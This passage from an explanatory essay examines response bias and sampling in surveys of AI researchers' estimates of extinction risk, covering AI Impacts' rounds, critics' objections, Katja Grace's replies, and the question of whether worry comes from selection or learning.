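| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Approached prominent experts | over 300 | – | Ordinary researchers |

The highest response rate in the table, 55%, comes from one of the narrowest lists, 92 chosen specialists. People are more likely to reply when they know the sender and work on the subject, so this response is no better a guide to AI researchers in general than a 10% response from nearly 20,000 authors. AI Impacts' list at least has a clear rule. Anyone can look up who published at the six venues, and the organisers' opinion of a researcher doesn't affect whether they invite her.

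AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the 15% response rate for its 2023 survey was broadly typical or high. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and implied a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the survey was badly run, but a survey with a normal response rate for its size can still be badly biased.

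The rule also excludes people. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts' list omits the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who publish there study harms such as discrimination. They might give extinction a lower probability than other researchers do, or a higher one if they trust the developers less. When AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion probably didn't cause much of the change between 2022 and 2023. But all six are mainstream technical venues, so the comparison gives little idea of how adding the ethics conferences would change the results.

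### Staff at the frontier companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have been publishing less and less at the six venues, so AI Impacts thinks their researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 round (Portfolio, 2026). These researchers know the most about unreleased systems, and their careers and often their money are tied to those systems' success.

If frontier-company staff should have made up a tenth of the sample but were missing altogether, the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more would describe only the other nine tenths. The true share would be 46% if none of the missing staff put the risk that high, and 56% if all of them did. Their absence therefore makes little difference to a survey of the whole field, but it matters far more to anyone who wants to know what the people building these systems believe.

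Public statements by people at AI companies can't take the place of a survey. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade warns that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

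The participants in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) include "key technical staff at frontier AI companies", a group the Forecasting Research Institute designed the panel partly to reach. The institute looks for the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. This makes the panel useful to policymakers, but the institute relies on its own judgement of who is prominent rather than a fixed rule.

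### How much the missing answers could change

The 2024 round shows how little a survey proves by arithmetic alone when most people don't reply. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 1,489 people answered one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Of these, 51%, or about 759 people, gave a chance of 10% or more. The share among everyone invited is

share = 0.075 × 51% + 0.925 × q

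where 0.075 is the proportion who answered the question and q is the share of the silent who would have given 10% or more. If q is zero, the overall share is about 4%. If q is 100%, it is about 96%. With no assumption about the people who did not answer, the survey rules out almost nothing.

The 19,874 people invited included some who were ineligible, and AI Impacts discarded 472 of the 2,052 replies for this reason. If the same proportion of those who didn't reply were ineligible, about 15,300 invitees were eligible, and the range narrows only slightly, to between 5% and 95%.

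Both ends of that range are absurd, since they require every silent researcher to be on the same side of 10%. A more useful exercise is to ask how much likelier one side would have to be to reply. If people who give 10% or more are k times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is

0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49k)

| Who is likelier to reply | True share at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| People at 10% or more, three times as likely | 26% |
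| People at 10% or more, one and a half times as likely | 41% |
| Both equally likely | 51% |
| People below 10%, one and a half times as likely | 61% |
| People below 10%, three times as likely | 76% |

For the true share of worried researchers to be under one in ten, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply as the others, which is hard to believe when the invitation was an email about AI progress. A threefold difference is harder to dismiss. When AI Impacts posted its 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, though, a commenter did a similar calculation and called even a threefold difference implausibly large, because the invitation had so little to do with risk. The commenter added that the groups the survey team had compared, such as academia and industry or junior and senior authors, differed by a factor of about 1.5 at most.

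Those gaps are a useful guide, but they don't measure differences in opinion. AI Impacts could check whether people who replied were more or less likely to work at a university than people who didn't, because that information is public. It has no such record of what the people who didn't reply believe about extinction. Someone's opinion could affect their decision to reply more than their job does, especially if the survey is known for that opinion.

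Another commenter objected that leading medical journals generally expect response rates of at least 60%, and that computer scientists they knew said the results did not match their colleagues' views. The journals' rule is meant to limit this uncertainty, but the commenter's acquaintances are a much smaller and less random sample than the survey's.

### Thomas Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, who refused to fill in the 2023 questionnaire, told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He pointed to those that tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but thought the survey as a whole was about how much to worry, when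 researchers should be assessing each risk carefully.

His complaint is about the questions, but his refusal to answer them also affects the sample. If researchers who reject the survey's outlook don't respond, the results will overstate how many researchers share it.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam and a critic of the survey, took part in 2023. He regretted it because the questions mention extinction without describing how it would happen, but his answers are still in the results. Mitchell didn't reply, simply because she seldom answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that ignoring such emails leaves the survey with junior people and those who are keen to be heard.

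Katja Grace has answered the worry about who replies in some detail.

#### A neutral invitation

The invitation to the 2023 survey gave its subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people can't have accepted or refused because of the extinction questions. But they could look at the questionnaire before deciding whether to answer it. AI Impacts says that about 15% of those who look leave without answering anything, and that these people can see at most the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction.

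That figure gives a rough limit on how much the results could be skewed by people who look at the survey and then decline to take it. Suppose that 15% also left in 2024, and that all of them would have put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10%. Including them would lower the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more from 51% to about 43%. The median would drop below 10%, probably back to the 5% of earlier rounds, but a large minority would still see a substantial risk.

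People who remember earlier surveys will recognise this one, whatever the invitation says. Dietterich compared the questions with those of "previous years", so he evidently knew what to expect. The emails also carried the organisers' names and linked to earlier results. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is well known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Response rates before reminders were 8% to 9% for every combination of logos. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, and similar response rates don't prove that the same kinds of people replied, since a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics.

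In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link for explaining why they didn't want to take part. Twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they thought such surveys lead to, such as pressure to slow AI down. Grace treats this as a hint that objectors might be around 10% of those who don't respond. If so, and if all the objectors would have answered below 10% while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share answering 10% or more would be 46% instead of 51%. But with only twelve replies, the real proportion of objectors could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly half. The twelve also chose to explain themselves, which most non-respondents didn't, so they may not be typical.

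#### Payment

It's unclear how well the $50 payment attracts people who don't care about the subject. One of the organisers said in the forum discussion that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate, so money may not be why most people reply.

AI Impacts' funding has also caused suspicion, since some of it comes from backers of effective altruism who are concerned about existential risk. Grace replies that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend it that way and then slant the results. That is a reasonable defence against deliberate slanting, but organisers can favour a way of framing a question without noticing.

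#### Answers to individual questions

In 2023, 95% of the people who answered any question reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The response rate was similar for the extinction questions. Grace calculates a worst case in which the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

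This rules out the common suspicion that sceptics start the survey and quit when they reach the extinction questions. It also makes it less likely that many people refused to take the survey because they expected those questions, since people who objected that strongly should also have quit on reaching them. This second inference is weaker, because people who dislike a survey enough to ignore it differ from those who get halfway through.

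#### Subgroups

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest. Nearly everyone who works on AI safety would presumably choose that answer, so they made up at most about a tenth of the sample. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if everyone who chose the top answer did so, between about 31% and 45% of the other respondents must have done so too.

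People at the other end had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was 5%, the same as the overall median. Someone who has hardly thought about a danger would be unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it.

This is Grace's best evidence, and it makes committed activists a very unlikely source of the 5%. But it doesn't show that researchers who ignored the survey would also have given 5%. Some might have ignored it because they find all talk of superhuman machines silly, and they would be missing from the "very little" group however little they had thought about the subject. Medians can also hide differences between groups. So many people answer in round numbers that two groups can share a median of 5% even when many more people in one of them answer 10%.

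Together, the replies address bias within the questionnaire much better than bias that arises before anyone opens it. Given these replies, it is quite possible that the true 2024 share was 40% or 60%, but very unlikely that it was 10%.

They don't answer Dietterich's objection to the questions, but the results count against part of it. The HLMI-value question, which makes the assumption he dislikes, drew fewer high answers in 2023 than the extinction questions, which don't make it. The survey could also have produced a reassuring result. If most researchers had answered 0%, as a quarter did for the worst outcome in 2022, it would have been good evidence that the field was not worried.

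Some better tests would be fairly cheap to run. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. In 2022 reminders roughly doubled the response rate, so AI Impacts could also compare people who answered the first email with people who needed several. If the late repliers were much less worried, the people who never replied probably would be too.

There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do aren't necessarily confident that it will be safe, but people who think their work might help end humanity have a good reason to choose another career. A higher response rate wouldn't correct for this, because people who left the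 field years ago aren't on the list of those invited.

### Region and career stage

AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of people who had not replied in 2023. Sex, region and seniority were among the largest differences between them and the people who had. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who replied expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate would shift the overall result by less than one percentage point, even if the share who put the chance at 10% or more differed by 20 points between women and men.

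Region matters more for opinion. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as researchers in general, and they gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment. According to Grace and colleagues, people who had studied in Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. If they had been represented proportionally, the AI Impacts results would show slightly more worry. The NLP metasurvey reached even fewer researchers in Asia, so its 36% may be a little low if the same pattern holds in NLP.

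The response data support Mitchell's suspicion that senior people reply less often. Suppose that half of all authors are junior and that they are one and a half times as likely to reply as senior authors. They would then make up 60% of the sample. If the share who put the chance at 10% or more were ten percentage points higher among junior people than among senior people, the published figure would be one point too high. The groups would have to disagree far more than that to distort the result seriously. AI Impacts found that Americans, Europeans and Asians, and people in industry and academia, all had medians of at least 5%.

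The characteristics that AI Impacts can look up explain very little of the disagreement about catastrophe. Opinions differ much more between groups that people join because of what they know or believe about the danger.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Well-known researchers disagree widely about "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the source of such differences.

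Field found that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. He thinks this gap affects how people judge the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises his results as a split between experts who see AI as a tool that people can control and give a low probability of doom, and those who see it as an agent that people can't control and give a high one.

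The correlation doesn't show that reading more about AI safety would make unconcerned people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary than people who think the idea is nonsense. Someone who sees AI as a tool may also have met the arguments in ordinary language and rejected them without learning the technical terms.

AI Impacts' results make it less likely that knowledge strongly affects the estimates, at least among conference authors. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave probabilities similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of respondents who hadn't. But people can think a lot about the subject without knowing the literature, so both findings could be right.

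### The Harvard audience and the existential-risk leaders

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took audience questions. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey, which they report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

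About 180 people came to the talk, and 89 of them answered the questions both before and after it. Before the talk, their median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment fell in the 40–60% range. Two changes to AI Impacts' question may have raised that median. Soares and Kestin told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven ranges instead of a blank, with 40–60% in the middle. Unsure people often pick the middle option. The audience was also probably more worried about AI than the public to begin with, since people who think the danger is imaginary seldom attend talks about it. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence.

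The survey also recorded how people's answers changed, according to how much they said they had already heard or read.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

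One more person had heard nothing before. The overall average rose by about six points. Newcomers' answers changed most, which would be expected if the talk taught them something, but the event had no comparison group, and people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

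People who had heard a great deal about the arguments before the talk were not noticeably more worried at the start than people who had heard little. If hearing the arguments had made this audience so worried, those who had heard more should have arrived with higher estimates. This suggests that the talk attracted people who were already inclined to worry. The evidence is weak, though, because everyone in the room had chosen to come, and a beginner who goes to such a talk is probably already more worried than most beginners.

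A February 2026 poll covered 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the existential-risk and AI-safety communities who were about to attend a summit on the subject. This group had much more knowledge and an even stronger reason to be worried. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nobody gave less than 5%, which was the median among conference authors in 2023.

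The leaders' question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so their figure for AI alone would be lower. It also had a deadline, which AI Impacts' general question lacks. The 59 are only the people who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Still, a community that exists to prevent existential catastrophes is unlikely to include many people who think they are nearly impossible.

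### Selection or learning

People who work on AI risk give higher estimates than other AI researchers. Worried people may choose to work on the subject, or people who work on it may learn things that make them worried. A survey taken at a single moment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

If 100 of 1,000 students put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other 900 put it at 2%, their average estimate is 3.8%. If half of the worried students and 5% of the others then go into AI safety, the field gets 95 people whose average is about 11.5%, though none of them has changed their mind. If 95 students instead enter regardless of their views, their average starts at around 3.8%, but what they learn on the job could raise it to 11.5%. A survey of the field would find the same average in both cases.

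Neither explanation shows who is right about AI. Selection can produce estimates worth taking seriously, since people may choose a field because they have understood a danger that others have missed. Learning can mislead newcomers, who absorb their colleagues' assumptions along with the evidence. If learning is the main cause, other researchers' estimates should rise as the arguments spread, but if selection is, they may hardly change.

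The evidence is mixed. The Harvard newcomers shifted their views after an hour of argument, while the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and their median estimate barely moved. Those sceptics were mostly superforecasters whom the institute had chosen for their strong disagreement, and neither group resembles the ordinary machine-learning researcher who has never looked into the question.

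The most useful data would follow the same people over time. Someone could ask new doctoral students in computer science for their estimates before they choose a specialism, and again every year. Any difference at the start between future safety researchers and the rest would be selection, and any extra rise after they specialise would suggest learning. The survey would have to keep following people who leave, because the average estimate in a field also rises if its less worried members quit. The institute's expert panel questions the same people for three years, but most of them chose their careers long ago.

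AI Impacts could measure learning more directly with an experiment. It could pay a random half of a few hundred conference authors to read the best arguments on both sides and the other half to read about something unrelated, then ask everyone its usual question six months later. Random assignment would make the two halves alike at the start, so a lasting difference in their answers would come from the reading.
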